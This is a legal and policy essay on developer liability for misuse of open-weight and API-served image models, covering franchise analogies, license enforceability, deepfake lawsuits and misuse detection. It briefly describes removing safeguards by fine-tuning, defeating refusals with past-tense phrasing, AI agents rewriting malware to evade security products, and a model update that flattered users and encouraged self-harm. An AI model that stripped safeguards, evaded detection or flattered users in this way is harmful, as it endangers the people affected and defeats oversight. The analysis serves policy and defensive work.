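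Emerson suggests that lawmakers would more easily accept a narrower rule, under which a trademark's owner is liable only if the harm is related to the use of the trademark. A customer who was hurt after relying on the name might have a claim. He concedes that liability for the name alone could lead to a great many lawsuits and end franchising, and that customers might pay higher prices.

He also proposes a formula to limit the franchisor's share of the damages. The share is the market value of the franchisor's intellectual property minus the total fees its franchisees have paid, divided by those fees. If the property is worth $100 million and the fees come to $80 million, the franchisor pays 25 percent of the damages. But if the property were worth $200 million, the franchisor would pay 150 percent, and if a developer gives its model away, the fees are zero and the formula is undefined.

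A rule based on the name would matter most to an AI developer like Meta, because it has a naming rule for Llama derivatives. A business that chose "Llama-Watercolor" because it trusted Meta might have a claim if the model proved dangerous. Heron's developer could reduce its risk by forbidding those who adapt the model to use its name. The woman, who was never a customer, would gain little either way.

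### Applying the test to three AI companies

Sykes's test can help identify who controlled the practice that caused a particular harm, even though an API customer isn't a franchisee and a court might not treat it as the developer's agent.

Suppose someone uses the card company's app to make a nude picture of a classmate, and the filter on Heron's API lets the request through. The API provider wrote that filter, runs it on every request, and can change it overnight, so it controls the daily operation of the practice that failed. It doesn't control the card company's advertising or how the company stores customers' addresses, so it wouldn't be responsible for false ads or leaked addresses.

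The answer changes if the card company can adjust the filter. When a provider offers a strict and a lax setting and the card company picks the lax one, each has some control over what gets through. A provider that only recommends a filter has less control. In *Wu v. Dunkin' Donuts* (2000), a federal court in New York held that the franchisor wasn't vicariously liable for security failures connected with the rape of a franchisee's employee. The franchisor had made security recommendations but hadn't controlled what the franchisee did. A developer that publishes a suggested filter alongside its weights is in a similar position.

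Vicarious liability would be harsh even for the API provider, because it would have to pay for the card company's wrong even if it had run the filter carefully. No filter catches everything, and Ramakrishnan's objection to making developers pay for all misuse applies here too. Using control to decide who owes a duty of care would be fairer, and courts do this when someone sues a franchisor for its own negligence. The provider would then be liable if it had run the filter carelessly.

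A developer that has published a model's weights has a license that restricts their use, and perhaps a right to end that license. Arby's had those powers too, along with a right to inspect the restaurant, but it didn't control how the local company supervised its staff. Under the same test, the developer doesn't control what the card company does with a copy on that company's machines. The developer does control its decision to publish, its own upload and any warnings it gives, so it can be negligent in those.

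Suppose a hosting company downloads Heron, trains it on watercolors and runs it for the card company. It receives the requests, chooses the filter and can switch the model off, so it is in the same position as the API provider on filtering. It is also responsible for the changes its training made to the model, including any it didn't intend. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened a model's safeguards. The hosting company should therefore test the watercolor version instead of assuming that Heron's safeguards survived.

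Responsibility can also be shared. If Heron had always tended to produce sexual images when asked for a picture of a children's party, its developer could be liable for the defect because it controlled the training that caused it. The hosting company could be liable for the lack of a filter because it controlled whether the images were filtered before they reached the card company's customers.

### Where the comparison fails

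Franchisors deal with a manageable number of businesses. Domino's had about 9,000 shops worldwide. Lee monitored 101 of them, and by her account she visited Poff's every two weeks. At 101 per person, Alibaba would need about 1,500 people to monitor the Qwen derivatives that Hugging Face counted in August. Software could do part of the monitoring, but only for models that people have published.

A franchisor also knows whom it is dealing with, whereas a developer does not interview the people who download its model. Most Domino's franchisees had managed one of its shops for at least a year, and Poff had to complete training before he could open his own.

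Franchisees pay royalties, which can fund inspections. Arby's also required insurance, so people harmed by the restaurant's carelessness had someone to collect from. A developer could require insurance in a commercial license, but it could not check whether a stranger with a free copy had bought any.

A franchisor can also inspect more easily than the developer of a published model can. Arby's had a right to enter the restaurant and test its products, and Domino's sometimes had people place undercover orders to check on a shop. The developer of a published model may not know where a copy is running, and usually has no right to inspect it even if it does know.

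Perhaps the most important difference is that ending a license stops a franchisee from trading under the name that brought in its customers, but leaves a Heron user with a copy that works as well as before. In July 2009 Domino's ended its contract with Poff's company over problems unrelated to Patterson, and Poff apparently then filed for bankruptcy. Sykes refused to treat the power to end a license as control, and the developer's power is much weaker than Arby's was.

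The comparison works better for an API. Its customers have accounts and usually pay, and the provider can inspect them and cut them off by closing their accounts. The number of customers is still a problem. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models had more than 18,000 client organizations by late 2023, twice the number of shops Domino's had. But the provider can check them all with the same software.

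### Whether the rule rewards giving up control

If responsibility depends on control, a company can reduce its responsibility by controlling less. Emerson explains that a franchisor that steps in when customers complain gains more control, which makes it more likely to be liable for other incidents, so franchisors have a reason not to step in. Domino's left hiring and supervision to Poff and had no procedure for harassment complaints from its franchisees' employees. Patterson's father apparently had to use a phone line meant for complaints about products and service. An AI developer could reduce its control by publishing the weights or by leaving all filtering to its customers.

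Some attempts to avoid responsibility by giving up control would fail. Under both rulings, a right to control can be enough for liability even if the company never uses it. Baxter added that a franchisor with general control over the relevant operations can't escape liability merely because it never set a policy on the conduct in question. By the same reasoning, an API provider that stopped reading its abuse alerts would still be responsible, because it could resume at any time. A developer that publishes the weights, however, gives up the power to see and stop what people do with the model.

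The best reply is that the developer chooses to give up control, so it can't use the loss of control as an excuse, any more than someone who lets a tiger out of its cage can. Buytaert writes that if a model made catastrophe much easier, its release "could be the last moment anyone had meaningful control". The law could therefore place a stricter duty on the developer before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish.

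*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what such a duty might involve. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, wrote the framework with Z.AI, also known as Zhipu AI. It covers only open-weight models close to the most capable ones available. The framework treats an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a model kept behind an API, because a developer can catch some later misuse through an API but not after publishing the weights.

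Tse and colleagues propose that developers consider where people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A release is too risky when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. They recommend an overall judgment instead of a score for each factor. Whether a release is too risky can change over time. For example, a model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous once defenders can fix them faster.

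Like Ramakrishnan, they want developers to find out before release what a model can do without its safeguards, for example by retraining it to remove them. The results would help place the model in one of three zones. A developer can publish a green model, because the risk remains acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, perhaps through an API or to approved researchers first. The developer holds back a red model.

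According to the framework, Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Approved security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access and opened an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This suggests that a company can be more cautious and still publish its weights. But this is one example, from a company describing its own conduct, and under the framework developers judge their own models.

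The framework would also have done little for the woman. Its red lines cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and large-scale manipulation, so Heron might well have been green. For harm on the scale she suffered, the developer's duty before release would probably still be ordinary reasonable care.

Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met that standard, though he thought one eventually would. Tse and colleagues also compare a model with what is already available, but they warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable by itself.

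These positions are compatible as long as the framework is voluntary, because a developer can reasonably withhold a model on weaker evidence than a government should need to block its release. They conflict if the law makes cautious thresholds compulsory, since someone would then have to bear the burden of proof when tests were inconclusive. Tests often will be inconclusive, because researchers can't yet reliably measure how well safeguards resist retraining. For the most capable models, there is a good case for placing the burden on the developer, because a mistaken delay can be corrected, unlike a mistaken release.

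But care before release can't replace every later duty. If new evidence shows that a published model belongs in the red zone, other people have to help contain the danger, and they can help only if the developer tells them about it.

### Rules for developers and for people who modify models

Lawmakers could also write rules directly for people who modify models. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compared this option with two others for Britain and the European Union.

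| Option | What it might involve | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate those who modify models | Registering, testing the new version, replacing lost safeguards, reporting incidents | Covers many small firms and individuals; some can't comply, and others may ignore the rules |
| Regulate the original developer | Testing how others might modify the model, vetting customers, monitoring fine-tuning, enforcing license terms | Often impractical for published weights; may lead developers to forbid useful changes or monitor customers too closely |
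| Add no new regulation | Clarifying how negligence law applies, publishing voluntary guidance | Negligence claims come after the harm; careless developers may ignore guidance |

For published weights, regulating whoever modifies the model follows control most closely, since only that person decides how to retrain it. For an API, regulating the original developer makes more sense, because the provider can see what customers use for fine-tuning and refuse it. But if the rules apply only to original developers, a company barred from training its model on certain dangerous data could set up a subsidiary to do it. Williams and colleagues suggest that the law could hold responsible whoever has economic authority over the work, much as Werdegar wanted to look past Domino's contract to see who was really in charge.

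They recommend combining the options. Governments would publish guidance first. Any rules for original developers would require those developers to consider how others might modify their models. Governments would regulate modifiers directly only later, and only if modified models were causing enough harm to justify it. In early 2025 the researchers found few verifiable examples of such harm, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused it.

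Under their proposal, the direct rules would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had another reason to believe the risk had become unacceptable. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the changes hadn't raised the risk too far or that steps had been taken to reduce it.

One possible warning sign is the amount of computing used to modify a model. Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a high threshold, such as 10 percent of the amount that brings an original model under regulation. But they report that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training, so many important changes would fall below the threshold. Regulators would therefore have to rely mainly on whether someone knowingly altered the safeguards.

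The app builder did that, but the rules probably wouldn't apply to him. Williams and colleagues propose regulation mainly for the most powerful general-purpose models, and Heron only generates images. Even if the rules covered Heron, the builder sells nude pictures of strangers and is unlikely to register with a regulator. Such rules would be more useful to a company that hosts a modified version of a powerful model, because it has customers to keep and may not know what it should test.

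## Whether developers can enforce limits on use

Heron's restricted license already forbids what the app builder did, and the trademark view assumes that the developer can enforce that ban. But a court might decide that the ban has no legal force, or the app builder might never have agreed to it.

### What a responsible AI license says

BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM, wrote a responsible AI license called OpenRAIL-M that any developer can attach to a model. Suppose Heron's developer uses it.

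Clause 2 gives anyone "perpetual" and "irrevocable" permission to copy, adapt and distribute the model for free. The permission is subject to the license's other terms, but no clause ends it when somebody misuses the model. The developer would have to argue that the permission never covered the misuse. Black Forest Labs would have an easier argument because it can end its non-commercial license whenever it likes.

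An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses. Some, such as exploiting children, are already serious crimes. Others are very broad. Users may not give medical advice with the model, publish its output without saying that a machine made it, or "disparage" other people. A restaurant critic who used the model to sharpen a harsh review might break the last rule.

The attachment also bans impersonating people without their consent, for example with deepfakes. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licenses, explains in its *FAQ* that the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M license, designed with image generators such as Stable Diffusion in mind, leaves out the items on impersonation and labeling. That license still bans harassment, so the app builder's pictures would probably break either version.

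Under clauses 4 and 5, anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must put the same restrictions into their own agreement as an "enforceable provision", give recipients a copy of the license, and mark the files they changed. They can otherwise choose their own terms, so the adapter could sell the watercolor version. As written, the restrictions cover almost all distribution of Heron and its derivatives, because offering the model through an API counts as distributing it, and a new model that someone trains on Heron's pictures to imitate Heron counts as a derivative.

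The license is vague about who should enforce its limits on use. Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer, points out in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023) that a duty to include an enforceable term is not a duty to enforce it. Distributors must also "require" their users to comply, which could mean anything from sending a warning to filing a lawsuit. If the app builder started from the watercolor version, it is unclear whether the adapter has to act against him, and whether the developer can sue the adapter for failing to. It is also unclear whether the woman in the pictures could sue for breach of the license.

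Mitchell thinks a stronger license could solve these enforcement problems. It could require anyone who redistributes a model to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the original developer, and it could let victims sue. This would in effect create a contractual duty to supervise, but only for those who accepted the license.

### The clause on restricting a model remotely

Clause 7 reserves the developer's right to restrict use that breaks the license, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. It also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version.

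A developer's right to restrict use means very little for a downloaded copy. BigCode, which released code-writing models under a related license, says in *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* that its models have no built-in mechanism for restricting them. Someone who hosts a model behind an API can cancel a user's access key, but weights on a home computer can be run without one.

Heron's developer could distribute the weights with a program that requires authorization from the developer's servers before drawing each picture. But as Henderson and Lemley explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the software that runs a model is fairly simple and users can replace it, so the app builder would choose a program without this check.

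The duty to update may be more useful. If the developer fixed the defect that made Heron draw sexual images of children at a party, the card company would have to make a reasonable effort to switch to the fixed version. According to the RAIL Initiative, BigScience had this kind of critical failure in mind. But some developers complained that users might have to bear the cost of every update, even one that made the model worse, and BigCode's license and another later license dropped the duty.

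A victim might also cite Clause 7 in court as evidence that the developer had a right to control how the model was used. In the franchise cases, judges looked at a company's right to control a practice as well as its actual control. The developer would answer that it can't exercise that right over a copy it can't reach, which should usually be enough.

### Whether copyright protects weights and outputs

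A copyright owner can normally enforce a license's conditions because copying without permission is illegal. Henderson and Lemley argue that developers probably have no copyright in a model's weights or its outputs. If so, people can copy them without the developer's permission, and the conditions attached to that permission become much harder to enforce.

The argument about copyright in outputs is simpler. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office said it would not register material that a machine produced without creative input from a person. It compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. If someone asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the machine determines the rhymes and the words. A user might have some claim to a picture of a fox in a raincoat if they contributed enough to it, but Heron's developer would not. Most developers don't claim their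 models' outputs anyway, and BigScience gives up nearly all such claims in its license.

Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. People choose the training data and method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers, and nobody decides what each one should be. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and a model's weights are arguably just a procedure for turning a request into a picture.

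The best counterargument is that courts protect ordinary software's object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Someone who downloads Heron copies the whole file, much as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. The distinction seems sound, but they present it as a prediction about what courts will do, and a judge impressed by the human choices behind a model could decide differently.

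A developer might instead claim copyright in its collection of training data. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a telephone directory was not creative enough for copyright, and gathering whatever is available on the internet doesn't seem much more creative. Even if the collection qualified, the weights rarely resemble it closely enough to count as a copy. Henderson and Lemley also consider a trick in which a developer makes its model memorize a text it owns, then argues that anyone who copies the model copies the text. But that argument would help the authors who are suing AI companies, since they already argue that models contain copies of their books.

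Even if copyright protects a model's weights, a developer can't use it to enforce every restriction in a license. A copyright owner can sue for infringement only over limits closely connected to the acts that copyright covers, such as copying and adapting. Other promises in the license are only contract terms. The developer would have a reasonable infringement claim against the app builder, who copied and retrained Heron to make something the license forbids, but a much weaker one against a customer who typed an abusive request into the app without copying or adapting the weights.

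### Whether a contract can replace copyright

If the app builder accepted Heron's license, the developer could sue him for breach of contract even without owning a copyright. But contract law is mostly state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts," state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption prevents companies from using contracts to control what Congress left free for everyone to copy, so it can apply even to material that has no copyright.

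Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Easterbrook enforced terms that banned commercial use of a database, reasoning that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright. Many courts follow him and would probably let a claim against the app builder go ahead.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, is less willing to enforce companies' terms of service. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, didn't own the lyrics but accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. In 2022 the court rejected Genius's claim because Genius was using its terms to control copying, which copyright law governs.

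In May 2024 William Alsup, a federal trial judge in Northern California, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*. Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold them. X didn't own the posts, but it claimed that its terms forbade collecting them. Alsup held that X was trying to set up a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had created, partly because X's terms would have left no room for fair use, which allows some copying without permission. His concern was with terms that a company imposes on hundreds of millions of people, which he distinguished from a contract that two sophisticated businesses negotiate.

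A license on a popular model looks more like X's terms than like a negotiated contract. Still, Henderson and Lemley think bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable than other terms. A ban on harassment restricts what people do with a copy, while a ban on training a competing model on the developer's outputs tries to control copying itself. Courts have made a similar distinction. The clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch used a photograph of surfers in an advertising campaign and sold shirts like the ones they were wearing. The surfers' claim survived because the company had done much more than republish the photograph.

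On that reasoning, a ban on nude pictures of real people should be among the easiest terms to defend. Alsup also said that his rule does not cover state privacy laws, which have a purpose similar to the ban's. But a developer earns nothing by enforcing the ban, and Henderson and Lemley expect companies to enforce their terms against competitors long before they enforce them against harassers.

Developers have another reason not to sue. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms may have forbidden it. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce its own terms strictly, website owners could use the ruling against it. If the court sided with the app builder instead, the ruling could weaken every developer's license.

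Even a developer that won in court might not gain much. Heron's developer would find it hard to show how much money it lost because somebody else sold nude pictures. A court order to stop would be more useful, if the app builder could be found and was willing to obey it.

### Laws against breaking locks and hacking

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Heron's developer had trained the model to refuse requests for nude pictures, and might argue that the app builder bypassed such a measure when he trained the refusals away.

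Henderson and Lemley think a developer would fail if it used the anti-circumvention rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) to sue a user for removing a model's refusals. The developer has already given the user the complete model file, and the law protects only copyrighted works. Refusals also control access poorly, since researchers have defeated some models' refusals by putting a request in the past tense. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that this part of the DMCA does not prohibit getting around a model's safeguards, including by fine-tuning.

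The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), is no more help. Many courts once applied it to people who had only broken a website's terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited it to people who enter a computer, or part of one, that is closed to them. The app builder was running his own copy of Heron on his own machine, so he did not enter a computer that was closed to him. A developer that offers its model through an API might be able to use the law against a banned customer who bypassed its login system to get back in.

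### People who never saw the license

Unlike copyright, a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Most American courts enforce a website's terms if the site gives reasonable notice of them and a link that is easy to see. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion also make people click to accept the terms. If the app builder got Heron from a page like that, the contract binds him unless it is preempted.

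A user who got the model from someone who had removed the license has not agreed to any terms. Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. They also found a page run by Stability AI where anyone could use one of the company's image models without seeing a link to any terms. The developer could sue whoever removed the license, if that person had accepted it, but the lawsuit would not bind the people who had since downloaded the copy.

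The best evidence on how often license documents go missing comes from *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 124,278 supply chains. Each chain runs from a dataset to a model trained on it to an application that uses the model. The researchers started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, followed the links uploaders had declared between models and datasets, and searched GitHub for code that loads the models.

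Jewitt and colleagues then selected the chains in which all three parts were labeled with a common permissive license (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). Those licenses require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the license text and copyright notice. The researchers used a license-scanning program to check whether each part came with at least 90 percent of the license text and a notice naming an owner.

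| | Full license text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,015 datasets | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| 4,077 models | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 16,408 applications | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organizations did no better than hobbyists. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organizations on Hugging Face, only seven had both documents. Of the 2,104 applications that used models with both documents, only 121 (5.75 percent) kept the model's copyright notice.

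The likely reason is that Hugging Face lets an uploader choose a license from a list and displays it as a label, while GitHub users have a strong custom of including a license file. A missing file therefore doesn't mean the uploader was hiding anything, and a user who sees the label can easily look up the standard text. The scan also missed some files with unusual names, but far too few to change the result.

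Jewitt and colleagues didn't examine licenses with use restrictions, and developers who care enough to choose one may take more trouble over the paperwork. But a responsible AI license depends on each person in the chain passing on a long document, and the audit shows that people often fail to pass on even short licenses. If the label is only "OpenRAIL", the card company can't learn from it that giving medical advice is forbidden, and the app builder has a better argument that nobody told him the terms.

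### How many models have restrictions, and who checks

Responsible AI licenses are common, though much less so than permissive ones. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Only about 650,000 had any license. Of those, 12.1 percent (roughly 79,000 models) had a license with use restrictions, and 61.5 percent had an open-source license. The licenses they counted as restrictive include Meta's Llama license and similar company licenses.

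The researchers also built a website that generates custom licenses from a menu of 25 restrictions, ten of them compulsory. People used it to make more than 300 licenses in 14 months. Bans on deception and disinformation were among the most popular, and bans on uses that risk death or injury were the least popular. The researchers suspect that people find it harder to imagine a text generator injuring someone.

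The researchers plainly want these licenses to succeed, yet they call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". Existing software can find licensed code inside another program, but it can't easily detect what somebody is using the program for. A scanner might show that the card company and the app builder both run Heron, but not that one makes greeting cards and the other makes nude pictures.

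McDuff and colleagues suggest better ways for the public to report violations, along with technical methods of tracing a model or its outputs. They note that universities and small organizations, which often lack the resources to investigate, have the most trouble finding out how people use their models. A law that took away developers' rights for failing to look for violations would therefore hurt these organizations most.

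### The case for using these licenses anyway

Courts do enforce open licenses on ordinary software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that the terms of a free software license were enforceable conditions under copyright law. Jewitt and colleagues cite a French appeal court that awarded substantial damages in 2024 against the telephone company Orange for breaking the GPL. If a court accepted that copyright protects model weights, a developer could rely on rulings like these. If it didn't, *ProCD* would still help in much of the United States against someone who had clicked to accept the license.

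Contracts work best between companies that know each other. Fastcase licensed legal data to Alexi, a company that uses AI to write research memos, and later sued it. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), a key question is whether training AI counts as "internal research purposes" under their agreement. Both sides already know who the customer is and that a contract exists. Heron's developer would be in a similar position if it sued a business that had bought a commercial license.

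A license can also influence people without a lawsuit. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* argues that the restrictions deter misuse because a developer could always decide to enforce them. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can work surprisingly well, at least on people who read the terms and could be found by a court. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel obliged to keep a contract even if the law wouldn't enforce it.

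License terms mostly restrain people who cause little trouble. A card company's lawyers will read the license, but an app builder won't. The terms may even discourage useful work. For example, Meta's Llama 3.2 license forbids people to get around the model's safety measures and makes no exception for researchers who want to test them.

The most practical way for a developer to enforce limits is to ask the host to remove the model. The RAIL Initiative advises developers to send a friendly message first, since the violation may be a mistake, and then to ask the site to take the model down. It regards going to court as exceptional. A host can remove a model under its own rules without deciding whether copyright protects the weights. If somebody had uploaded a version of Heron made for undressing people, the developer could probably have got Hugging Face to remove it.

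Private limits also have an appeal because a company can forbid some kinds of hate speech and disinformation in a contract, while the US Constitution's protection of free speech may prevent lawmakers from banning them. Henderson and Lemley see this appeal but worry about giving a few companies so much power over what people can say. Like Stallman, they would rather have legislatures ban the worst uses.

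### What developers have actually enforced

Henderson and Lemley found no developer that had sued over misuse by the end of 2024. They thought nude images made with Stable Diffusion would have been a perfect test case, because the license prohibits harassment and many people were plainly breaking it. Some developer may have sued since then, and letters between lawyers often stay private, so there is probably more enforcement than the public record suggests.

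API developers enforce their rules more readily because they don't need a court. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer that had built a chatbot imitating presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a political group that supported him. Companies can also misuse this power. Midjourney, which sells access to an image generator, once warned in its terms that it would "come find" users whose copyright infringement cost it money. It withdrew the warning after complaints from researchers who were testing whether image models could reproduce copyrighted work.

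There is less evidence on whether developers can enforce limits on published weights. In 2023, when unofficial copies of Meta's first Llama model were spreading online, Meta used another part of the DMCA, which lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing copies. It gave up after the copies multiplied and some recipients began to contest the requests. Meta's later notice to the Heretic project worked better, but Heretic was a public project whose volunteers responded to messages. Neither episode settled whether Meta's terms are enforceable.

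Sometimes outsiders notice a possible violation first. According to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Within hours, an independent developer found the connection in data sent by Cursor's API. A co-founder of Cursor admitted that the company should have disclosed its use of Kimi. Moonshot said that Cursor was using the model under an authorized commercial partnership, so there may have been no violation.

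The missing credit was in a famous product that many programmers had reason to examine. Nobody outside the company would have noticed if Cursor had used Kimi on its own computers to harass somebody. Even so, the case suggests that a developer can learn a good deal by reading what strangers report, and the woman's letter to Heron's developer was such a report.

A duty to enforce would be reasonable only if it required effort rather than results. In a few days, and without a ruling on copyright, the developer could have read the letter, looked at the app, written to its owner and asked its web host and payment company to drop him. But it could not have guaranteed that a judge would uphold the license.

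### The San Francisco case

In August 2024 David Chiu, the city attorney of San Francisco, brought the best-known legal action against misuse of open image models, suing the operators of 16 websites that made fake nude pictures of real people. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). Chiu's deputy, Yvonne Meré, said victims struggle to find out which site made a picture because nothing in the picture identifies the site.

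Henderson and Lemley noted that the operators had allegedly modified open models, but San Francisco's claim didn't rest on any model's license. The city sued under California's law against unfair business practices, which lets public lawyers seek court orders and civil penalties. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) named five companies and five people as defendants and left room for 50 more whom the city had not yet identified.

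The city got results within a year. In June 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) announced that ten sites were offline. One defendant, Briver LLC, had agreed never to operate such a site again and to pay the City Attorney's Office $100,000 in civil penalties. None of that money was compensation for the women and girls in the pictures.

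The city kept learning of new sites. By February 2026 Chiu had sued the operators of 22, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that in July the city turned to distributors, sending Apple and Google letters demanding that they act on 13 apps in their stores.

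Other authorities have brought similar cases. In September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced that it had used a court order to seize the web addresses of 12 sites, which had made sexual images of about 1,200 people without their consent (*Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). It is unclear whether those sites used open models.

Government lawyers avoid most of the problems that a developer faces, and preemption is much less of a threat to a claim about sexual exploitation than to one about copying. San Francisco's case did not depend on any rights the models' developers had under their licenses.

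This weakens the objection that forfeiture would leave nobody able to stop the app builder. But it also makes forfeiture look less useful, since developers seldom use the right they would lose and might not be able to enforce it. A more useful duty would be to pass credible complaints to the authorities. Heron's developer could have forwarded the woman's letter to a city attorney on the day it arrived, along with anything it knew about the app builder's account or his copy of the model.

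## What a developer can see and stop after release

How much Heron's developer could tell a city attorney depends on whether the app builder used the API or downloaded the weights. If he used the API, the developer may have his payment details, his requests and the pictures. If he downloaded the weights, the developer may have only a name from a download form, or nothing.

All four kinds of supervision get harder once the weights are public, some much more than others.

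| | API release | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Watch use | Possible, except where customers or resellers hide the end user | Impossible for private use; partly possible for public uploads and products |
| Enforce terms | Possible against an account, though the person may open another | Partly possible, if the developer can find the violator or a host cooperates |
| Warn users | Possible for account holders; partly possible for the people they serve | Partly possible, through public notices |
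| Withdraw or repair | Possible | Impossible for copies that other people hold |

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it couldn't have taken back the old one.

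### How an API provider finds misuse

A provider can start by checking who its customers are. It might ask for a phone number, a payment card or proof that a business exists, and can refuse connections from certain countries. These checks put off casual abusers and give investigators leads, but determined people get around them. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that Russian propagandists reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from, because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia.

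The provider can also run classifiers, which are programs that score each request or answer for signs of a forbidden use. A classifier can block a request or flag it for someone to review later. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) add that a provider can monitor the model's internal computations and the hardware it runs on. They think monitoring can catch some bad behavior but has substantial limitations.

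People then review what the software flagged. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page explains that the company's investigators also get leads from partner organizations and public sources. They work out what a person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. Then they ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the company's defenses. The woman's letter to Heron's developer would have been a good lead for a team like this.

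OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two influence campaigns whose accounts the company had banned. In one, Russian operators ran a fake research center and recruited people in Latin America to work for it, apparently without telling them who was behind it. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. In the other, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names.

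Both groups also used ChatGPT for office paperwork. The Iranians drafted internal reports, and the Russians wrote updates for their bosses that exposed campaigns not previously attributed to Russia, as Huo (2026) explains in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another operation, which used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. Its operators also had ChatGPT polish work reports, and these revealed their thinking about operational security.

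This would have been much harder to learn from what the campaigns published. Much of the fake center's material was original research by employees who thought they had ordinary jobs, so even a perfect detector of AI-written text would have missed that material.

Still, the bans came late. The earliest Iranian article OpenAI found appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month of the announcement. Closing the accounts didn't remove the articles, and OpenAI didn't identify the people or organizations responsible. Bans also don't stop other groups from trying. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned another cluster of Russian accounts, which promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

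Anthropic has also found out a great deal about some of its users. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group used Claude to run much of its hacking. Whenever a security product detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote the software until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organizations that the group had targeted and the online name of one of the group's operators. It says it shares such findings with the authorities where appropriate.

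These reports are good evidence that an API provider can sometimes discover who is misusing its model and why. They reveal little about how often providers succeed, because companies can only report the misuse they caught, and Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases. There is also little independent evidence. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of the security of hosted language models, found that researchers test defenses on real commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks.

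### Why most alarms are false

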